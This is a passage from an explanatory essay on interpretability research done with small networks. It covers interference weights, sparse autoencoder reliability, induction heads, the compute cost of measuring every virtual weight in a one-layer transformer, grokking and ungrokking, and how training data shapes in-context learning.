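where the semicolon separates the rows. The 1s pass each feature through to its own output and are useful. The −1s exist only because the features share a dimension, so they are interference weights. A researcher who took every virtual weight at face value would wrongly conclude that the network uses each feature to suppress the other.

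Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of interference weights. One defines interference as the difference between the observed weights and ideal weights, which are roughly those that training would find if it could adjust every connection between features separately. The other counts a weight as real, rather than interference, if removing it alone noticeably raises the loss.

Both definitions give the same result for the two-feature example. The ideal weights are 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so the −1s are interference. At p = 0.1, removing one of the 1s raises the loss by about 0.032, while removing one of the −1s lowers it by about 0.002. The definitions can give different results when superposition makes a useful weight smaller than it should be. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the comparison with ideal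 weights, but the whole observed weight is real under the removal test.

In their simplest experiment, Olah and colleagues trained two networks, from different random starting points, to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen similar patterns in a one-layer transformer in 2023. But Olah and colleagues designed the toy model to match these patterns and stopped its training early because that improved the match. The resemblance therefore shows only that interference could have caused the transformer's patterns, not that it did.

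Real and interference weights differed in size in this toy model, so a researcher could discard the small ones. That would not work for some features in the 2023 transformer, where the two kinds of weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap with a harder task, in which 128 features passed through 16 dimensions and affected one another through a random pattern of connections. They could not find a version that kept all the realistic properties once training was complete.

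The researchers also tested quick ways to pick out the real weights, such as by size or by average effect on the output. These shortcuts did better when judged by how much of the weights' total benefit they preserved than by how many real weights they found. Preserved benefit is arguably the better standard, since some real weights matter far more than others. The researchers ask readers to treat everything in the note like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

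Limited compute is part of the reason for using a toy model here, more so than in 2022. Both definitions apply to production models in principle, but ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections, and Olah and colleagues say that checking all of them is intractable. Unlimited compute would not fully remove the need for a toy model, because virtual weights are only as reliable as the list of features they connect, and nobody can check that list for a production model.

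### How much the assumptions decided

A sceptic could say that the 2022 paper found superposition because its researchers designed the experiment to produce it. They chose sparse, mostly independent features, made the hidden layer linear, and gave the network fewer dimensions than features.

The model's design forced features to correspond to directions, because the only route into the hidden layer was a matrix, and it also imposed the shortage of dimensions. But the network was free to drop the surplus features, and it did so when features were common or when there was no ReLU. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training can lead to superposition if a network's features are sparse and linear. Evidence about whether features in real networks are sparse and linear has to come from elsewhere.

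One test of linearity came from a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Earlier researchers could read the state of the board from its activations with a small nonlinear network but not with a linear method, which seemed to count against linear features. Olah suggested that the features might still be linear if the transformer represented the board differently. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, found that the transformer linearly represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Nanda notes in a comment on the 2022 paper that this confirmed a risky prediction of the linearity hypothesis. This is good evidence, although it comes from one network playing one game.

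The weakest of the assumptions is that features are independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this assumption gives an incomplete picture of superposition, because features of real text are correlated. They trained the same kind of network on passages from Wikipedia, with each feature recording whether one of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The researchers therefore knew the true features, and the correlations between them came from real writing.

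Interference often helped these networks. The direction for "December" overlapped with that for "Christmas", so the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words made the reconstruction of "Beatles" more accurate. The months formed a circle, and words with related meanings formed clusters, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Other researchers have found such circles and clusters in language models. The regular polygons in the 2022 paper don't describe these arrangements well.

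The 2022 paper had anticipated part of this. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on correlated features and found that the networks placed those features side by side when there was no room to keep them at right angles. They also said that the geometry was among the findings least likely to carry over. Prieto and colleagues accept that the older mechanism, nonlinear filtering, still operates. In a network with 800 dimensions, 4,073 words depended on it, while the 522 most frequent words did not. Their criticism is about how realistic the toy data should be, and they support it with another small network whose features they know.

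### From the toy to language models

The 2022 paper cited some observations that fit its account. For example, in InceptionV1, an image classifier, neurons in later layers respond to more unrelated things than those in earlier layers. The toy model predicts this because later layers probably detect rarer features. But such neurons are weak evidence of superposition because, as Shi and colleagues explain, they also appear when a network has enough dimensions for all its features but the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons.

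A more direct approach is to look for the overlapping directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to reconstruct each set of activations from only a few of them. Soon after the 2022 paper appeared, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture tried it on toy data and found features almost identical to the true ones. Their attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or had not trained for long enough.

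Anthropic obtained clearer results in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which applied a sparse autoencoder to the MLP of a one-layer transformer. Olah and colleagues recount that the extracted features included one for Hebrew and one for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI then applied the method to frontier language models and, according to Prieto and colleagues, again recovered interpretable features.

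This progress supports the practical advice of the 2022 paper, which proposed searching for such a dictionary but warned that this would be a major engineering challenge for a large language model. It supports the theory less, because the researcher decides how many directions a sparse autoencoder has. A dictionary with more directions than the model has dimensions therefore does not prove that the model represents that many features. A direction that people can interpret may also play no part in the model's computation.

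More recent tests cast doubt on how much the dictionaries reveal. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. On activations from real models, the random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing a model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. Such scores therefore cannot show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. They also don't show that superposition is absent, because the autoencoders or the tests may be at fault.

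Artificial data with known features makes the problem easier to locate. In the same study, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. On a production model, a researcher could have measured the 71% but not the 7–9%. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) identifies one way autoencoders fail. If a researcher allows too few directions to be active at once and the true features are correlated, the autoencoder blends those features together, even when their directions in the network don't overlap.

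These failures also seem to occur with language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that their artificial benchmark reproduces several known problems with autoencoders trained on real models, including good reconstruction from poor features. It also revealed a new problem, in which a more flexible type of autoencoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting interference without learning the true features.

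Researchers can also use artificial data to check the benchmarks. Google DeepMind has since retreated from sparse autoencoders, but groups that still work on them need to know which scores to trust. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained autoencoders with deliberately damaged ones and with a perfect one built directly from the true features. A reliable benchmark should give the perfect autoencoder the best score. Nobody can run this check on a production model, because building the perfect autoencoder requires already knowing the features it is meant to find.

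## Transformers small enough to measure completely

Researchers can know what a network ought to contain by inventing its training data. They can also train it on ordinary text but keep it small enough to write out every connection between its inputs and outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic took the second approach in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a year before Anthropic's paper on superposition. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers.

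"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" explains that modern language models were so large and complex that it was most fruitful to start with the simplest ones and work up. It leaves out MLPs partly because the researchers had made little progress in understanding them, and calls this a major weakness. In Weisberg's terms this is Galilean idealization, but the obstacle was a lack of methods rather than compute. Anthropic already had large models, and the paper acknowledges that experiments on them informed its approach.

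### Expanding a transformer into paths

The simplest case has no layers at all. A matrix E turns the current token into a vector, and a matrix U turns that vector into logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. If t stands for the current token, then

logits = UEt.

The product UE is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The network predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

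An attention layer adds a term for each attention head. The logits at position i become

UEtᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i, j) UMₕEtⱼ,

where aₕ(i, j) is the share of its attention that head h at position i gives to position j, and Mₕ is the matrix that determines what the head copies from there. A second table for each head scores pairs of tokens and so determines the attention shares. Elhage and colleagues had simply multiplied out the layers, so that each term follows one path from an input token to the output. The entries of UE and UMₕE are virtual weights from tokens to logits.

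A head's two tables describe three-token patterns. For example, if "keep" appears earlier and the current token is "in", a head can make "mind" more likely to come next. The tables also explain why a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must make the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely too. What the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the current token.

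The researchers thought they understood the one-layer model only in the sense that someone might understand a large database. They knew how the model worked, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table had some 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to keep in mind.

### How two layers continue a pattern

Most heads in the one-layer models copied earlier tokens to places where they could plausibly recur. The two-layer models learned a better method, which relies on what Elhage and colleagues named induction heads.

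Suppose a text mentions an invented surname, Zorblat, which the model splits into the tokens "Zor" and "blat". A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "blat" now records that "Zor" came before it. When "Zor" appears again, an induction head in the second layer compares it with these records. The best match is at "blat", so the head attends to that position and makes "blat" more likely to come next. This lets the model complete a name that never appeared in its training data.

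A one-layer model can't do this because its heads choose where to attend by comparing the current token with each earlier token, and that comparison doesn't include what came just before the earlier token.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also examined the weights and found that the matrices involved in matching and copying tended to map tokens to themselves, as the account requires.

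Even at this size, the researchers' first description was incomplete because a bug in their software had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens rather than just the previous one.

### Induction heads in larger models

Induction heads would matter little to anyone studying Claude if they existed only in two-layer networks without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore looked for them in 34 transformers, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between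 the 50th token and the 500th.

The researchers could not reverse-engineer heads in models with MLPs, so they identified induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head had to attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and make that token more likely as the next prediction.

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is a unit of loss, and a reduction of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct token about 10% more probability on average. Induction heads formed during the same period. To check that this was not a coincidence, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could mix information about the previous token into its comparisons, which allows an induction head to form in a single layer.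 With this change, one-layer models also showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

The most direct test was ablation, or switching off individual heads in a trained model. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. The results were harder to interpret in small models with MLPs, because removing a head can also disturb the MLPs that use its output. The researchers had no ablations for the large models. They graded their own evidence as follows.

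| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The correlations were also less precise in the large models, because the researchers had about 15 training snapshots of each, compared with 200 of each small model. Other mechanisms that combine several heads might have formed in the same interval, and larger models have room for more of them. The 13-billion-parameter model contained heads that passed the test for induction and also handled more abstract patterns, such as matching words in an English sentence with their French and German translations. These examples make the hypothesis plausible but don't show how much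 of the model's in-context learning it explains.

Models can also produce the same behaviour with different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has another kind of induction head, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. These heads do the same thing as those in the two-layer model, but a researcher who knew only the two-layer circuit would have misunderstood how they work.

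Later work supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off every induction head in three language models while they predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion became much worse but stayed above chance, which suggests that it had another way to do part of the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that induction heads matter in models thousands of times larger than a typical toy, at least on artificial sequences, though these models were still much smaller than a frontier model.

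Researchers also still use small transformers to study how induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task changes its parameters along only 19 independent directions. In the paper's experiments, three of these directions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the input's length. The proof depends on the simplified task and architecture, so more compute would not extend it to an ordinary language model.

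Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models in 2022, although they didn't need to train them because Anthropic was already using them in other projects. In a footnote, they point to the compute needed for analysis, which they say grows as N^1.33 for a model with N parameters, because larger models have more heads and each test takes longer. But a rough calculation suggests that the amount was manageable. Testing each of the largest model's 1,600 heads on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one snapshot, or two days on four A100s at full speed. Priorities or engineering effort may therefore explain the missing ablations as well as compute does.

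That calculation treats each head as one part, so even the largest model has only 1,600 parts to test. Researchers who want to test individual connections have far more parts to test.

### Every connection in a one-layer model

Five years after the 2021 paper, researchers at Anthropic returned to a one-layer transformer to look for interference weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, they had found that many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected that these weights were interference but had no further evidence. The 2025 toy model of interference weights had shown that a weight's effect on the loss could identify interference, but only in a network trained on synthetic data.

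Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a transformer with about 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of ordinary English text and computer code. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, and a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens. The researchers simplified the architecture by leaving out normalization, a step that rescales activations in most transformers, so that every path through the network is an exact product of matrices.

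The MLP needed an extra step because its individual neurons respond to unrelated things. The researchers trained a transcoder, a network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a larger set of features (4,096 in this case), only a few of which are active at a time. They added the transcoder's errors back in, so the expanded model gave exactly the same outputs as the original.

They then multiplied out the matrices between every pair of endpoints, which produced six families of virtual weights. The counts below follow from the model's dimensions, with 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions).

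| What the weights connect | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, to set attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

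The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the loss on average, the same measure used in the 2025 toy model's removal test. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the average loss. Weights that are harmful or have no appreciable effect count as interference.

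For a weight w that leads directly to one logit, the estimate of effectiveness is

effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the strength of the source, such as a feature's activation, and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. If s and w are both 1, effectiveness at that position is 0.08 nats when p is 0.2 but only 0.00005 when p is 0.0001.

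For the same kind of weight, an exact formula gives the change in loss from removal:

change in loss = log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw if the target token comes next.

The last term, sw, is zero if another token comes next. With s = w = 1 and p = 0.2, removing the weight would lower the target's probability to about 0.084, which would raise the loss by 0.865 when the target comes next and lower it by 0.135 when another token does. The weight therefore reduces the average loss if the target follows more than about 13.5% of the time in such contexts, and increases it if the target follows less often.

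### A connection that can only do harm

The main example in the paper is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E" because all the paths give it a fairly high score, even though the attention path contributes most to "ely" and the MLP path contributes most to "ATION".

The largest direct weight from "IN" to the logits goes to "utions". This looks like a mistake, and Turner and colleagues could confirm it because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever the weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. To their knowledge, no one had previously demonstrated an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

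The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little damage because "utions" is almost always improbable after "IN" anyway. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top group and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

Here the researchers had a kind of ground truth without using synthetic data. The connection links two tokens, so nobody has to interpret either end, and the training text is short enough to search for every occurrence of the pair.

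Large weights were sometimes helpful. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to Arabic script. Ranking weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic ones down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families to see how common this pattern was. The most effective weights were consistently helpful, and in each family the most effective one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

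They also removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Ranking the weights by size instead gave much worse results. But after the 85% cut, about 50 million weights remained, 17 times the original model's parameter count.

A better ranking would probably not solve this problem. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would require only about 2.4% of all weights, but that is still eight million weights, and the estimate ignores how removing many at once might affect the rest. The researchers concluded that the model is still dense when described in terms of tokens and features. They suspect that other units, such as groups of tokens from the same language or part of speech, might allow a simpler description.

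The study covers a single model, and the loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. The "utions" example shows that interference weights can arise from ordinary text, but the proportions could be quite different in a fully trained or deeper model.

### What it would cost to remove every weight

Turner and colleagues give two reasons for choosing such a small transformer. It let them use "the most accurate and expensive tools we have". Also, because tokens and logits need no interpretation, the MLP is the only part of a one-layer model where they have to worry about whether they have found the right features.

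Training compute can't have been the obstacle. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 6 × 2.9 million × 98 million, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an A100 at full speed would complete in about six seconds.

The cost of measuring helpfulness is very different. The following figures are simple arithmetic, not estimates from the paper. At two operations per parameter for each token, removing every virtual weight separately and testing the result on a billion tokens, the number in the researchers' sample measurements, would take

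331 million weights × 10⁹ tokens × 2 × 2.9 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The exact formula makes removal unnecessary for the three families that lead to logits. The other three contain about 210 million weights, which brings the total down to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, or about 9% if we include all six families. A university group with four GPUs would need about 30 years at full speed. Careful programming could reduce the computation, because a weight has no effect where its source is absent. The reduction would be smaller for weights that act through attention, because a token can influence every later position in its passage.

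The researchers therefore measured helpfulness only for samples of weights and for the weights in their worked examples. By the same calculation, testing 7,765 weights takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 26,000 times as much as training the model.

The compute this takes rises quickly with model size. Suppose every matrix in a one-layer transformer becomes twice as wide and twice as tall, while the number of heads stays the same. The model then has four times as many parameters, so each test takes four times as much compute. It also has four times as many virtual weights, because twice as many sources connect to twice as many targets. The total compute is therefore 16 times as high, the square of the increase in parameters. More layers make it grow faster still, since features in each layer can connect to features in all later ones.

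Fully measuring this model would take a month or two on a thousandth of Anthropic's estimated computing power, running at a third of full speed. Measuring a model ten times as large would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly six times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. For a model a thousand times as large, which would still have only 2.9 billion parameters, it would take more than 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

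If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute grows at the same rate as the compute needed to remove every weight. Removing every weight would therefore take roughly a billion times as much compute as training for a model of any size. A lab may have enough compute to train a model but not enough to study it this way.

Only the compute needed for the analysis limited the size of this model. If compute were free, Turner and colleagues could use their best tools on a larger transformer. They would still have a reason to keep the model small, because a deeper one would have more features that they might have identified wrongly. The scientific and budget reasons also overlap. The analysis took so much compute because they wanted to know what each connection does across all the training data, and a less demanding question would have allowed a larger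 model.

### Do cheaper approximations remove the limit?

Researchers don't need to remove every weight to estimate its effectiveness. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights from a single pass over 537 million tokens, because much of the calculation is the same for every weight. In the formula for weights that lead to logits, the average doesn't depend on w, so they could collect it once and multiply by ½w² afterwards. Running the model on that much text takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and calculating the scores adds to this.

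Turner and colleagues checked the approximation by comparing effectiveness with actual changes in loss, and found it reliable for the strongest weights but unreliable for those in the middle. A small model is useful for this check even if the approximation is meant for large ones. The researchers also say that their measures for weights that lead to features or attention scores don't scale well to frontier models, which still need substitutes that take less compute.

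Sampling weights can replace complete measurement for questions about proportions, but not for reading a whole model like a computer program. For a model with 2.9 billion parameters, testing 7,765 weights on a billion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 24 times the compute used to train Pythia-1B. A large lab could run this test and estimate what share of the connections are helpful, but it would not learn which ones. Even in the tiny model, a random sample of that size would include only about 190 of the eight million weights that provide most of the benefit.

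Anthropic's work on production models relies on another kind of approximation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with more interpretable features, using up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they corrected the replacement's errors and held the attention patterns fixed. They could then trace which features led to the output and check the result by altering those features in the original model.

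This method works on much larger models because it shows only which connections mattered for one prompt, not what each connection does in general. Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the general weights, but interference often made those weights harder to interpret. Turner and Batson both worked on that project before they studied the one-layer transformer. They knew how to study a production model, and they chose the tiny one for a question they could not answer with the larger-scale method.

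Better approximations will probably let researchers ask such questions of larger models, but will not by themselves make the answers understandable. In the one-layer model, even a perfect measure of helpfulness that required no computation would have left millions of useful connections to interpret.

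## Grokking, in-context learning and designed training data

Researchers can learn how a trained network performs a task by studying its weights, but they can seldom learn this way why training produced that method rather than another. To find out, they can change the training data and retrain the network from scratch. This works best when they control every property of the data and can repeat the training many times, because the result of a single run may depend on its random starting point. Both conditions are easier to meet with small networks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have run experiments of this kind to study how networks generalise, learn from examples in a prompt and acquire facts.

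### Generalising long after memorising

Grokking is a network's change from memorising its training data to generalising, long after it reaches perfect training accuracy. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested them on equations held out from training.

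The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, not as digits, so they could learn about a number only from the equations it appeared in. Without zero, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers renamed. Consistent with this, the networks needed about the same share of the equations to learn division as subtraction.

The transformers had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that turn symbols into vectors and back. In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the equations for division modulo 97. It learned to answer nearly all of its training equations correctly in under 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and its accuracy on the unseen equations approached 100% only after almost a million steps.

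Power and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. For one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, they trained on 25–30% of all equations. Within this range, removing each percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so removing five points would multiply it by five to eight. The time to fit the training equations hardly changed.

They also tested changes to the training method. The most effective was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. With it, the networks needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most of the alternatives. The networks still failed to generalise on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where they only memorised the training examples even when given 95% of the equations.

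The paper gives two reasons for using such small datasets, and only the second concerns compute. Unusual patterns of generalisation are much more pronounced on these datasets than on natural data, and anyone with a single GPU can quickly reproduce the experiments.

### Why a network would change its method

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation for why further training changes how a network computes its answers even after it gets every training example right. They mainly studied addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer with about 200,000 parameters.

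With weight decay, training reduces the sum

loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (parameter norm)².

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of all squared parameters, and α sets the strength of the weight decay. Even when every training answer is correct, larger logits reduce the prediction error by making the network more confident. But they require larger parameters, which increase the weight decay term.

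Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given parameter norm. A network may contain a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that are both correct on the training data. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can lower the loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one, which raises accuracy on unseen examples. This rise is delayed because the network learns the memorising circuit faster.

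The researchers first tested this reasoning in a simulation even simpler than the transformer. They replaced the circuits with two fixed tables of answers and let training adjust only how strongly each table affected the output. The memorising table needed twice the parameter norm to produce the same logits, so its weight-decay penalty was four times as large. The simulation reproduced grokking. The generalising table never came to dominate the output if it was made less efficient than the memorising one. When both tables were equally fast to learn, generalisation was not delayed.

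A generalising circuit is more efficient than a memorising one only when the training set is large enough. The memorising circuit has to store each new training example, while the generalising circuit already gives the right answer. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, memorising adds 1 to the squared parameter norm per example, while generalising needs a squared norm of 1,500 for any number of examples. Memorising is then more efficient with 1,000 examples, and generalising with 5,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover, here 1,500 examples, the critical dataset size. Doubling α would double both penalties, so it would not move the crossover.

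### Training a network to forget

The theory led to four predictions, which Varma and colleagues tested by training many networks.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, but generalising does not | Confirmed |
| A network that has generalised will return to memorising if further training uses too few examples | Confirmed, with a sharp threshold |
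| The strength of weight decay does not affect how much it forgets | Confirmed for addition and most other tasks |
| Near the critical dataset size, a network may generalise late and only partly | Observed in at least 6 of 200 runs |

To measure efficiency, they needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They produced memorising networks by giving the training examples random answers, which left no pattern to learn. For generalising networks they relied on the Fourier-based method that earlier researchers had found in modular-addition networks. It gives each possible answer c the logit

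Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes a few whole-number values. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. Wrong answers get lower logits. Varma and colleagues trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which this pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits.

The most striking result from Varma and colleagues is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to generalise returns to memorising. They trained networks on all 12,769 possible sums until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset of the same data. In one set of runs, they used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 sums, with ten random seeds for each. The networks still answered every sum in their subset correctly, but for those trained on the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. Varma and colleagues also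 found ungrokking in other modular-arithmetic and permutation tasks.

Partial generalisation, or semi-grokking, was much harder to produce. The researchers trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. One network ended at 83% accuracy on unseen sums. Another, trained on 1,532 sums, reached about 55% after eight million passes through its data, stayed there for ten million more and then rose to 100%. If 3% of runs show an effect, a team that does ten runs has about a 26% chance of seeing it, and would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance.

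Varma and colleagues say the theory allowed semi-grokking but did not strictly imply it, so ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory. They acknowledge that the critical dataset size is an oversimplification. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached about 70% accuracy on unseen sums, while some networks that had already generalised still scored about 70% after further training on only 800 to 1,000 sums.

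A larger gap is that the theory depends on weight decay, which OpenAI's best-known run did not use. Varma and colleagues suggest that training without weight decay also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly. This would explain why grokking is slower in such runs, though they did not test it.

Varma, Rohin Shah and Zachary Kenton, who worked together on the grokking paper, have also studied large language models. With others, they wrote a paper about extracting knowledge from these models, which Varma also discussed in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan.

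### Which data lead to in-context learning

Google DeepMind has also used designed data to study in-context learning, which here means learning a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to the parameters. GPT-3 could do this without being specifically trained to. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the cause was the transformer architecture or the training data.

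Ordinary text has several properties that might matter for in-context learning. Words come in bursts, so a rare name often appears several times on one page and then not again for a long time. A few words are very common, most are rare, and many change meaning with context. Researchers can't easily vary one of these properties in real text without changing the others, so Chan and colleagues built sequences from images of 1,623 handwritten characters, with 20 examples of each.

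Each sequence contained eight labeled images of characters, followed by one that the network had to label. A character always had the same label during training. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the final image also appeared three times among the eight. The network could therefore either copy the label from the sequence or use the label it had learned earlier in training.

Two tests distinguished these strategies. One used characters the network had never seen, randomly labelled 0 or 1, so only the examples in the sequence could help. The other used familiar characters, but the final character did not appear among the eight examples, so the network had to rely on what was stored in its weights.

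The 12-layer transformers learned more from context when more of the training sequences were bursty. They also learned more from context when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, and when each character had several possible labels. In most of these experiments, better in-context learning came with worse memory for labels. The models could do both when some characters were much more common than others, with frequency proportional to 1/rank. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern.

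Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, never beat chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and number of parameters. These comparisons are good evidence about causes within the experiment because the researchers changed one thing at a time. They make it plausible that the same properties in text led to in-context learning in GPT-3, but the study did not train any networks on text.

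Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning appeared and then slowly faded, while the networks relied increasingly on labels stored in their weights. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

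The team, from University College London and Google DeepMind, repeated the experiment under many conditions. Deeper networks did not consistently keep in-context learning for longer. Using more characters slowed the decline, and so did a moderately uneven distribution of characters. The researchers also replaced the images with token vectors from Meta's LLaMA language models, and in-context learning still faded whenever it appeared.

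A penalty on large parameters, similar to weight decay, prevented the decline in in-context learning for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the network, but the decline returned when the penalty was too strong. They describe this decline as the opposite of grokking, since the network replaces a more general method with a less general one. Varma and colleagues think circuit efficiency could explain both, because in-context learning generalises to new labels and should therefore be more efficient on a large enough dataset.

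Nobody had documented the effect in large language models when Singh and colleagues wrote. They suggest that language may delay it because text contains many rare words. Although the toy model had scientific advantages, they say limited training resources kept them from testing large language models, which they call a necessary next step.

### How a model learns facts about invented people

A network can only recall facts from its training data, but it is hard to establish which facts a model trained on web text has seen, how often and in what words. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) of ETH Zürich and Google DeepMind avoided this problem by using fictional people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers used interchangeable sentence templates to turn these facts into short biographies,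 then trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on them.

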